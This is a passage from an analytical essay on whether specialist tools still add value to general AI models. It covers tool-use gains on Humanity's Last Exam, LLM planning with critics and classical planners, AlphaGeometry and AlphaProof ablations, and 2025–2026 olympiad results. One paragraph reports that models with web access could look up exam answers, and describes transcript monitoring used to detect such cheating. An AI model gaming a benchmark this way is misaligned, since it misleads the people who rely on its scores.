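| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 2026 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

These pairs show no clear trend in the number of points gained. The 2025 gains run from 3.9 to 13.2 points and the 2026 gains from 7.9 to 17.3. But better models have fewer missed questions left to recover, and as a share of those questions, the 2026 gains match or exceed the largest 2025 gain. At least on this exam, better general models have not made tools less useful, though five models from five developers are too few to show that the gain is growing.

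None of the pairs separates the effect of code from that of web search. Many of the questions depend on specialised facts, so search may well account for much of the gain. In its run with tools, Mythos Preview could search, fetch pages and execute code, and the software also condensed its history every 50,000 tokens, up to three million in total. Some of its 7.9-point gain may therefore come from the harness letting it work for longer.

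Web access also lets a model find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the transcripts for signs of cheating. In an earlier system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more cases. The correction is tiny, but it doesn't account for any cheating the detector missed.

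Published scores are also easy to confuse. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that the official leaderboard focuses on models without tools, and that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part. Reports disagree about whether Grok 4 Heavy, the multi-agent version of Grok 4, used tools to reach 44.4%. Scientific American's account implies that it did, while the other July 2025 report says that it did not.

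### Can language models plan?

Planning has a better record of change over time, because researchers have long argued about it and have standard tests for it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models retrieve plausible plans from memory but cannot work out whether the steps fit together. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be executed and reached the goal.

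In one test, GPT-4 did worse at graph colouring when it criticised its own answers. The task is to colour each point in a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a framework that they called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model writes a candidate plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics check things such as whether each action is possible and whether the plan stays within budget. For PDDL problems, a standard validator does this. Soft critics judge style or preferences, and can be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again, until every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out. People help to define the rules once for each field and clarify the request once for each problem, but take no part in the loop.

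Any plan that passes is correct by the critics' rules, but the loop finds one only if the model eventually proposes it. On Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about restacking blocks, the loop raised the success rate from about 35% for GPT-4 alone to 82% within 15 rounds. On a logistics test it reached 70%. On Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and objects, it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely suggested a promising plan. In travel planning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's best result without the loop was 0.7%, and the loop improved results about sixfold, which would still leave most plans failing.

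Kambhampati and colleagues conceded that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient than their loop of a language model and critics on problems the planner can handle. They saw the loop's advantage in problems that are hard to describe fully in a planner's language, where separate critics can still each rule out one kind of mistake. They also thought it a waste to use language models only to translate problems for solvers.

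Later evidence has weakened the claim that language models can't plan. Corrêa and colleagues tested models without any tools on 360 new tasks from eight kinds of planning problem. The tasks were much harder than those in earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most five in PlanBench, the older standard test. The researchers also gave the models a scrambled version of each task, with random strings in place of every meaningful name. Scrambling doesn't affect classical planners, because they ignore the meanings of names.

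| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Training data may explain some of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's private reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types even with scrambled names. But on the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were scrambled, so memory cannot explain most of the result.

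On the persistence test, this result counts against the specialists, because the gap in coverage closed within a few years. But the planner is still useful. Scorpion Maidu solved more tasks than Gemini in four of the eight areas and fewer in the other four. Running both and keeping any plan that passed the validator would solve at least 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They run on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

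*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) uses PlanBench tests, including Mystery Blocksworld, to compare models working alone with the same models in a PDDL pipeline. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7% to 89.7%, but it changed Gemini 3 Flash's, already about 97%, by only 0.1 points. The planner seems to become less necessary as models improve, but its value does not fall steadily from one model generation to the next. GPT-5.4 gained substantially from the pipeline and reached 100% on three of the four tests.

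### A robot, a planner and an energy bill

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated robot arm. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack from one place to another, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one.

The neural system was π0, a general robot model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The researchers trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks. They also built a second version that received a perfect step-by-step plan. The neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking single blocks and inferred the rules of the puzzle from them. A classical planner then chose the moves, and small neural networks located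 the blocks and controlled the arm.

| | Neurosymbolic system | π0 alone | π0 with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three-block puzzle | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block puzzle, new to all | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

The neurosymbolic system used about an eightieth as much energy as π0 in training and a tenth as much in play. The training figure for π0 covers only its further training and leaves out the energy used to create the original model. That energy would be spread across all the tasks π0 can learn, whereas the neurosymbolic system was built for this one.

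Most of the gap on the three-block puzzle comes from π0's clumsy movement rather than poor planning. The puzzle takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, all seven succeed about 38% of the time, close to the 34% that π0 achieved. The same calculation for the neurosymbolic system, at 99% per move, gives 93%, and the system achieved 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attributed π0's failures mainly to poor execution, and the version of π0 with a perfect plan solved nothing.

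The four-block puzzle is stronger evidence for symbolic planning. Both versions of π0 appeared to repeat the movements of the three-block game, while the neurosymbolic system worked out a new plan. The researchers also tested language models as planners. Working from pictures, GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 84% of attempts and an invalid one in the rest, taking about a minute per attempt. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan.

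The winning system was a purpose-built combination of specialists with no general model, so it was not a hybrid in the sense used here. Its competitor was a general model with some extra training. The experiment shows that specialists can still be far cheaper and more reliable on a narrow job with explicit rules, but it is weak evidence about how much a planner adds to a strong general model.

### Neural or symbolic?

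Gary Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, took the robot results as support for a position he has held for years. He argues that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but poor at planning and reasoning, so developers should combine them with classical, rule-based methods. He called language models no substitute for well-specified conventional algorithms. He also described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as impressive but still prone to mistakes, and used it to illustrate that a neurosymbolic approach is only a starting point. He therefore seems to consider Claude Code neurosymbolic.

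This claim is easy to defend because the definition is broad. Scientific American's account of symbolic AI includes programming languages such as Python, and lists PAL among the neurosymbolic projects. By that definition, every chatbot that runs code is neurosymbolic, and in the results above, removing the symbolic part usually lowers the score. Many researchers would agree with Marcus about the direction. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, the vast majority said no.

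One could reply that tool use is the general model's own skill. In the polygon problem, the model found the equation, decided to test it numerically, wrote the program and interpreted the result. Python contains no knowledge of polygons. Reinforcement learning taught the model when to use the interpreter, much as school teaches people when to use a calculator, and we don't treat the calculator as part of a person's thinking.

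Both sides have a point about different parts of the system. The interpreter's exact execution is symbolic, and the model can't always reproduce it in text, but the ability to decide what to execute is neural. Marcus's argument is stronger for planners, which add their own search method, than for interpreters, which add only reliable execution.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to adding symbolic parts. He argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods which use ever more computation for search and learning have repeatedly beaten systems built on human insight. In 2025 he told Nature that the lesson still holds and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

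The planning results partly support him. General models went from solving none of the 360 tasks to solving 245, without anyone adding a symbolic component. His objection applies best to parts that people must write by hand for each field, such as LLM-Modulo's critics or Cyc's millions of rules. It applies much less to a code interpreter, which contains no theory of any particular subject, or to a planner's search algorithm, since search is one of the two methods he recommends. People also don't always have to write symbolic rules by hand. The robot system inferred its rules from demonstrations, though people had labelled the stages.

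Some researchers think the dispute over neural and symbolic methods is a distraction. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Nature that she would "do anything that makes my robots better". The dispute also doesn't settle the question of services against agents. It concerns what the parts of a system are made of, whereas the services and general-agent pictures disagree about how those parts divide the work, what decides which tasks to pursue, and whether those tasks end, so a neural, symbolic or mixed system could fit either picture.

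| | Bounded task set by a person | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Neural only | A model translates a document | A model runs an online business through conversation alone |
| Neural and symbolic | A chatbot runs Python to count Fridays | A trading system uses solvers and code to maximise the money in certain accounts |

Marcus could therefore be right about symbols even if Drexler was wrong about services. The trading system in the table resembles Drexler's example of an unsafe agent, and giving it a solver would only make it more capable. A purely neural translator is still a service, regardless of what Sutton's argument implies about its design.

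Both disputes involve the controller. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Nature that having neural and symbolic engines take turns is not enough. He wants a "conductor" that can oversee both, and said he would consider a flexible one that can work in any field to be artificial general intelligence. In LLM-Modulo, the conductor is a fixed program that can only prompt the model to try again. A general model trained to use an interpreter does much of the conductor's job itself, choosing when to compute, what to compute and when to stop, although a person still sets the problem.

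## What did general models contribute to AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof?

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, both from Google DeepMind, solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. A fixed program controls each system, and a language model works inside it. The original AlphaGeometry's language model was not general, because it was trained only on synthetic geometry proofs. General models were added later, and their most important use was translation.

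### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a symbolic engine does all the deduction. It applies a fixed list of geometric if-then rules and treats statements about angles, ratios and lengths as linear equations. For instance, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. The engine alternates between rules and algebra until it reaches the goal or can derive no new facts.

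Many olympiad proofs need a point that the problem never mentions, which geometers call an auxiliary point. The engine cannot invent one, so the language model does. A simple example is the theorem that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

1. The engine deduces everything it can from AB = AC and doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes one construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
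3. The engine runs again with D in the diagram. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.
4. On a harder problem the engine might still fail. The language model would then propose another point, and the loop would continue for up to 16 rounds.

The program explores many constructions at once. In each round, it keeps the 512 most promising lines of search and gets 32 proposals for each, while 10,000 processor workers run the engine. A bad proposal only wastes time, because the engine must still derive every step of the proof.

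To train the language model, Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, and the engine deduced what followed from each. A program then traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of an auxiliary construction. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included auxiliary points.

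The resulting model had 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. It could not have processed an olympiad problem written in English. AlphaGeometry therefore combined two specialist systems and was not a hybrid in the sense used here.

### The published ablation

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards, which people had translated into the engine's language.

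| System | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, writing proofs in prose | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with rules and algebra | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written heuristics proposing points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 problems. GPT-4 was the only general model in the comparison, and it added just one problem to the engine's total, even with detailed instructions and worked examples.

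AlphaGeometry solved fewer problems when its language model missed either stage of its specialised training. It solved 21 when the model trained only on the 9 million proofs with auxiliary points, and 23 when the model skipped the final stage, which concentrated on those proofs. Trinh and colleagues concluded that a model chooses better auxiliary points if it has first learned what the engine can deduce by itself.

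The hand-written heuristics ran on 250 workers for an hour and a half, roughly as much computing time as AlphaGeometry had. With computing time about equal, the seven-problem gap measures the trained model's advantage over that particular set of heuristics. It doesn't settle how much a trained model adds in general, because other researchers soon found stronger replacements for those heuristics.

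### Replacing the language model

*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) retested Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and checks whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, although their software could not express four of the 30. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each.

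Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21 problems without a neural network. Wu's method and the complete AlphaGeometry together solved 27, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with a program that adds auxiliary points. They also wrote a faster engine, which solved 15 of the 30 problems alone and 25 when the program added random points before each new attempt. Their full method, HAGeo, solved 28. It prefers points that look special in a numerical drawing of the problem, such as a place where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle.

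Random guessing works here because the engine can check each guess cheaply. If a random set of points has a probability p of unlocking a proof, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

HAGeo made up to 4,096 attempts per problem. If one random set of points in a thousand makes the proof possible, that many attempts have about a 98% chance of finding one. If only one in 100,000 does, the chance is about 4%. A trained model should therefore help most on problems where useful points are rare.

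Duan and colleagues tested this on 409 olympiad problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated from 1 (easiest) to 7. They gave the random method and HAGeo 2,048 attempts each, to roughly match AlphaGeometry's use of its engine.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
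| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

The language model did no better than random guessing at any level. This is a strong result, but the test conditions were hard on AlphaGeometry. It ran on one 64-core machine with a graphics processor and kept 16 lines of construction instead of 512. Each engine run was limited to 60 seconds, and AlphaGeometry's engine averaged 42.77 seconds over the 30 IMO problems, against 1.75 for the new one, so many of its attempts may have timed out. The comparison also changed both the engine and the source of the points. On a single machine, a fast engine with easily computed guesses made better use of computing power, but the test doesn't show what AlphaGeometry's model adds with 10,000 workers.

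Duan and colleagues also reduced AlphaGeometry's original score from 25 to 24 because its published proof of a 2020 problem assumed, without proof, that three points lie on a line.

### How the credit moves

The Shapley value averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be combined, so calculating it requires a score for the language model alone. No team measured this for the original model, but its successor could not write a complete proof without an engine, so zero is a reasonable estimate. With that estimate, the language model's share is half the difference between AlphaGeometry's score and the score of the engine with a substitute for the model.

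| Substitute for the language model | Score with substitute | AlphaGeometry's score | Language model's share | Engine's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 25 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Hand-written heuristics | 18 | 25 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| Random points, faster engine | 25 | 24 | −0.5 | 24.5 |
| HAGeo | 28 | 24 | −2 | 26 |

Every row uses the same language model, but the model's share falls from 5.5 problems to below zero. The engine's share in the last two rows also includes Duan and colleagues' improvements to the engine.

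The published scores cover nearly every combination, so the calculation can include Wu's method as a third part. With the zero for the language model alone, they are enough to divide the credit for all 27 problems that the three parts solved. The engine gets 13.8, Wu's method 9.3 and the language model 3.8. Adding Wu's method to the finished AlphaGeometry gained only two problems, but it gets much more credit than the language model because it solves 15 on its own. Adding the language model to the engine and Wu's method would still gain six problems.

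### What Gemini changed in AlphaGeometry 2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while the original AlphaGeometry solved 27. AlphaGeometry2's new language models build on the design and training software of Gemini, Google's family of general models, and learned from about 300 million synthetic theorems.

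Despite the Gemini name, most of the models now proposing points had no general knowledge. Chervonyi and colleagues trained two groups from scratch, one in AlphaGeometry's own language and the other with pictures of the diagrams. They also took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, already trained on mathematical text, and trained it further on the synthetic geometry. It solved about as many IMO problems as a model of the same size trained from scratch, so the earlier training didn't noticeably improve its score. Its suggestions differed slightly, though, so including it among several models helped the full system.

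Most of the improvement came from elsewhere:

- People extended the formal language, so that it could express 88% of the IMO's geometry problems instead of 66%.
- The researchers rewrote the engine. On 25 hard problems, its average running time fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.
- A new search program ran several differently configured searches in parallel and let them share the facts they had proved.

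The system relied heavily on search. The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems, and the full system solved 26 more, all of which needed auxiliary points. When a language model gave only its most likely suggestion, without a search, the system solved two of those 26. With 32 varied suggestions it solved nine, and with the full search it solved all 26.

Gemini did contribute as a general model, by translating olympiad problems from ordinary language into AlphaGeometry's. Chervonyi and colleagues gave it several dozen hand-translated examples, asked it to translate each problem five times, and then had it combine the five answers. It translated 33 of the 44 problems that the formal language could express. A system that relied on these translations could have solved at most 33 problems, so at least nine of the 42 solved problems needed human translation.

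### A general model in charge of the engine

The opposite swap puts a general model in control. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained InternThinker-32B, a language model with general reasoning ability, to use a geometry engine. Their system, InternGeometry, reasons in words before each action. It can add a point or propose an intermediate fact for the engine to check, and it reads the result before acting again. It can take 200 such steps in one attempt.

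With up to 256 attempts per problem, InternGeometry solved 44 of the same 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2. It trained on about 13,000 examples, compared with 300 million for AlphaGeometry 2. General training therefore seems to have replaced much of the specialised data, even though it brought no gain when Chervonyi and colleagues used a model only to suggest points.

The ablations fit this explanation. InternGeometry solved 35 problems when it could add points but not propose intermediate facts, and 23 when it also could not reason in words. It solved 20 when Zhao and colleagues removed the software that condenses its history, so the harness was as important as the model's reasoning.

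The lead of two problems is weak evidence that the general model is better at geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues had attributed their failures on those two problems, from 2018 and 2023, to theorems missing from their engine, and Zhao and colleagues had added several theorems to theirs. The general model's training data may also have included published solutions to old IMO problems, although InternGeometry solved the 2025 geometry problem too.

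### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and writes its proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Lean displays what is known and what remains to be proved, and a user advances the proof with short commands called tactics. For example, a tactic might introduce the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, a standard early step in showing that there is no largest prime.

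*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover network with 3 billion parameters. The network takes the current state of a proof and outputs possible tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and concentrates on the branches that look closest to a finished proof.

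The system loses one point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. If two parts need 4 and 9 more tactics, the system loses 9 points instead of 13, which encourages it to divide a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

The prover network is not a general model either. It was trained on a large body of code and mathematics, but it is used only to prove statements in Lean. Gemini's contribution was to supply problems for the prover.

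| Stage | Material | Gemini's job | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | None | Not counted in AlphaProof's own budget |
| Imitating people | 300,000 proof steps from Lean's mathematical library | None | About 10 TPU-days |
| Translation | About 1 million problems, turned into about 80 million formal ones | Translator | About 100,000 TPU-days |
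| Reinforcement learning | The 80 million, plus about 3,500 that people had formalized | None beyond the translations | About 80,000 TPU-days |
| Training on one target problem | Hundreds of thousands of variants of the target | Writes variants | Up to 500 TPU-days per problem on average |

A TPU is Google's own AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.

In the main training stage, a scheduling program gave the prover formal problems and chose at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each statement. Lean checked the result, and the network learned from its successes. The scheduler offered problems less often once the prover had mastered them, and allowed more search on those it kept failing.

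For a very hard problem, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the question. Gemini, guided by 791 examples, writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. Other software generates more by altering the problem's assumptions or goal. A copy of the prover then practises on the variants and the original problem. AlphaProof stops work on all of them as soon as it has proved the original.

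Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry and 189 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. People had formalized both sets.

| Computing per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
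| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

This table is the closest thing to an ablation of the variants, but the run in its last row used a thousand times as much computing as the run in its second. On the IMO problems, each tenfold increase in computing added about 4 points with search alone and about 5 with variants. Search usually brings smaller gains as it grows, so the variants probably contributed more than this comparison suggests, but showing that would require a search-only run with 500 TPU-days.

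### Translation as a service

Gemini's translation is a good example of an AI service in Drexler's sense, because the job is over once the formal statement is written.

To build the translator, Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro used those 50 as a guide to write similar reasoning for the rest, which gave about 7,000 training examples. Hubert and colleagues then ran a loop on problems that already had a correct formal version. The translator produced its own version, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the two were equivalent. Each success became a new training example, until there were about 70,000. This equivalence check, which a compiler cannot make, required a correct version to compare against.

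In a test on 50 representative IMO problems, experts judged only 60% of the finished translator's translations correct. Such errors would be serious for someone who wanted a particular theorem proved, but they do much less damage in training. Suppose a problem says that every whole number greater than 1 is smaller than its square, and the translator leaves out "greater than 1". The statement is now false, since 1 equals its own square, but AlphaProof can still learn by disproving it.

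Hubert and colleagues reported no version of AlphaProof trained without the translator, so its contribution has no direct measurement. It was probably very large. Without it, the prover would have had about 3,500 formal problems to practise on instead of 80 million. There is also a suggestive pattern in the scores:

| Field | Translator's accuracy, IMO problems | AlphaProof's best score, IMO problems |
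|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof did worst in combinatorics, the field where its translator was least accurate. Poor translations may have left it with too few good practice problems there. But combinatorics problems may just be harder, both to state in Lean and to prove, and the translator's accuracy was measured on only 50 problems.

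AlphaGeometry needed no translator for training because its engine could generate theorems from random diagrams. AlphaProof relied on many problems that people had written, almost all in ordinary language. General models were valuable to AlphaProof because a prover cannot read ordinary language.

### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 the two systems together solved four of that year's six IMO problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the solutions and gave all four full marks.

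Once the organisers released the problems, experts translated the five outside geometry into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. The judges had told DeepMind that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements. Four of these problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all functions with some property. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a Python interpreter, suggested 500 answers for each, and the correct answer was among them every time. AlphaProof then discarded wrong answers by disproving them.

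| Problem | Field | Wrong answers AlphaProof ruled out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 99% | AlphaProof proved it |
| 2 | Number theory | 98% | AlphaProof proved it |
| 3 | Combinatorics | No answer required | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | No answer required | AlphaGeometry 2 proved it |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Not reported | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | 7% | AlphaProof proved it |

Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of training on variants, much longer than the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each. Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, and only five contestants solved it.

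The human translations reduce the machines' share of the credit, but probably by less than one might expect. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to prove, so either people or Gemini could have translated those problems. The experiment doesn't show that the system could have managed entirely alone, because someone still had to recognise that the translations were right. Problem 5 was difficult even for the experts, who failed to formalize it on the first day.

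Gemini's answers were harder to replace, because AlphaProof could not start a proof without an answer to prove. All three of AlphaProof's solutions, worth 21 points, depended on Gemini guessing correctly. A mathematician could have made the guesses instead, but on problem 6, finding the answer is part of what makes the problem hard.

General models contributed least to the seven points for geometry. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 30 seconds, using one auxiliary point that linked the midpoints of two sides to the centre of the inscribed circle. HAGeo later solved the same problem in under 20 seconds with no neural network.

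### Both systems on the five tests

| Test | AlphaGeometry | AlphaProof | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | A fixed program alternates between engine and language model, but InternGeometry does as well with a general model in charge | A fixed program sets the tasks; Gemini translates, suggests answers and writes variants | Services, weakly |
| Breadth | Plane geometry only | Competition mathematics in Lean, with olympiad geometry left to another system | Services |
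| Persistence | A general model can take over the proposing, but the engine stays | Systems that write proofs in prose reached gold a year later | General agents, with the geometry engine as an exception |
| Removal and swaps | Random points can replace the language model; nothing has replaced the engine | People can replace the translator; nobody tested the prover without translated problems | Services in geometry, undecided for AlphaProof |
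| Bounds | Stops at a proof or a time limit | Trains for days on one problem, then stops | Services, weakly |

The breadth result needs a qualification. DeepMind used separate provers for geometry and for the rest of mathematics because Lean's library lacked the concepts to state many olympiad geometry problems, and that gap may close. Gemini, the general model, translated for both systems and was the only component that already worked across the two.

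According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), general-purpose reasoning in ordinary language replaced formal search at the 2025 Olympiad. The result on whether AlphaProof's approach persisted is based on that Olympiad.

AlphaProof's practice on variants is a small example of Drexler's claim that services can develop new capabilities without an agent. Given one hard problem, the system generates variants of it, trains a new specialist on them, and stops when it has a proof. Nothing in the process requires a lasting goal. But Lean can verify with certainty whether the system has succeeded, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a reliable check.

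## Have general models made specialist theorem provers unnecessary?

For the 2024 IMO, Gemini translated AlphaProof's practice problems and guessed answers, but a specialist prover found the proofs. At the 2025 IMO, general models wrote complete proofs themselves.

### Olympiad scores in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, it worked in ordinary language and kept to the contest's 4.5-hour limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, which earned gold. According to Google DeepMind (2025), IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they apply to students.

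OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes the result to a general-purpose reasoning model. According to a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), that model worked without tools or Lean and had about as much thinking time as the students. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. The organisers certified Google's score, while OpenAI reported its own. Neither company needed a formal prover to reach gold, but somebody had to check the proofs.

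In July 2026, two Chinese companies claimed the first perfect scores by AI models at the maths Olympiad: Huawei, for its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu, for dots-note-3.0. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported Xiaohongshu's claim, using the name of the company's social network. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored a perfect 42 that year. According to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that its solutions had gone to the organisers for grading. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) describes both scores as officially graded, but the statement it quotes in support comes from Xiaohongshu, not the organisers.

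Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul, agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, which makes these four scores much weaker evidence.

Lean checks proofs automatically, so the results don't depend on who graded them. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general models Axiom Math's formal statements of the six 2026 Olympiad problems. Their harness, also called h1, connects a model to Lean and keeps it working until it finds a valid proof or exhausts its budget. GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six for about $8 each, and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for about $54 each. These results are not contest scores, because h1 had no time limit and did not have to translate the problems into Lean. Still, by 2026 general models could do the kind of formal Olympiad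 proving for which DeepMind had needed AlphaProof two years earlier.

### Hilbert: a reasoner joined to a prover

In 2025, formal proving lagged well behind proving in prose. PutnamBench is a collection of more than 600 problems from past Putnam competitions, stated in Lean. General reasoning models could solve about 83% of them in prose, as judged by human checkers, while the best publicly available specialist provers proved about 13% in Lean. The general models understood the mathematics but struggled with long formal proofs. The provers wrote good Lean but did poorly at work that depends on language, such as correcting errors or using existing theorems.

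Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, joined the two. Apple and the University of California San Diego developed the system, in which a fixed program directs a general model (the reasoner), a specialist prover, a search engine for Lean's mathematical library, and Lean itself. Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole proof.
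2. If all four fail, the reasoner looks up relevant theorems, writes a proof in prose and turns it into a Lean outline. Since n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), the outline might contain two smaller claims, that the product is even and that it is a multiple of 3. A placeholder stands in for each missing proof.
3. Lean checks that the smaller claims would together prove the theorem.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each claim. For any claim left over, the reasoner judges whether it is true at all, and if so tries to write a short proof itself.
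5. The program splits any remaining claim into smaller ones and repeats the process, up to five levels deep.

Varambally and colleagues tried different reasoners and provers on MiniF2F, a set of 244 school-competition problems, and two of the pairs on PutnamBench.

| Reasoner | Prover | MiniF2F | PutnamBench, of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 99.2% | 462 |
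| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 98.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 94.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 96.7% | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 90.8% | 88 |

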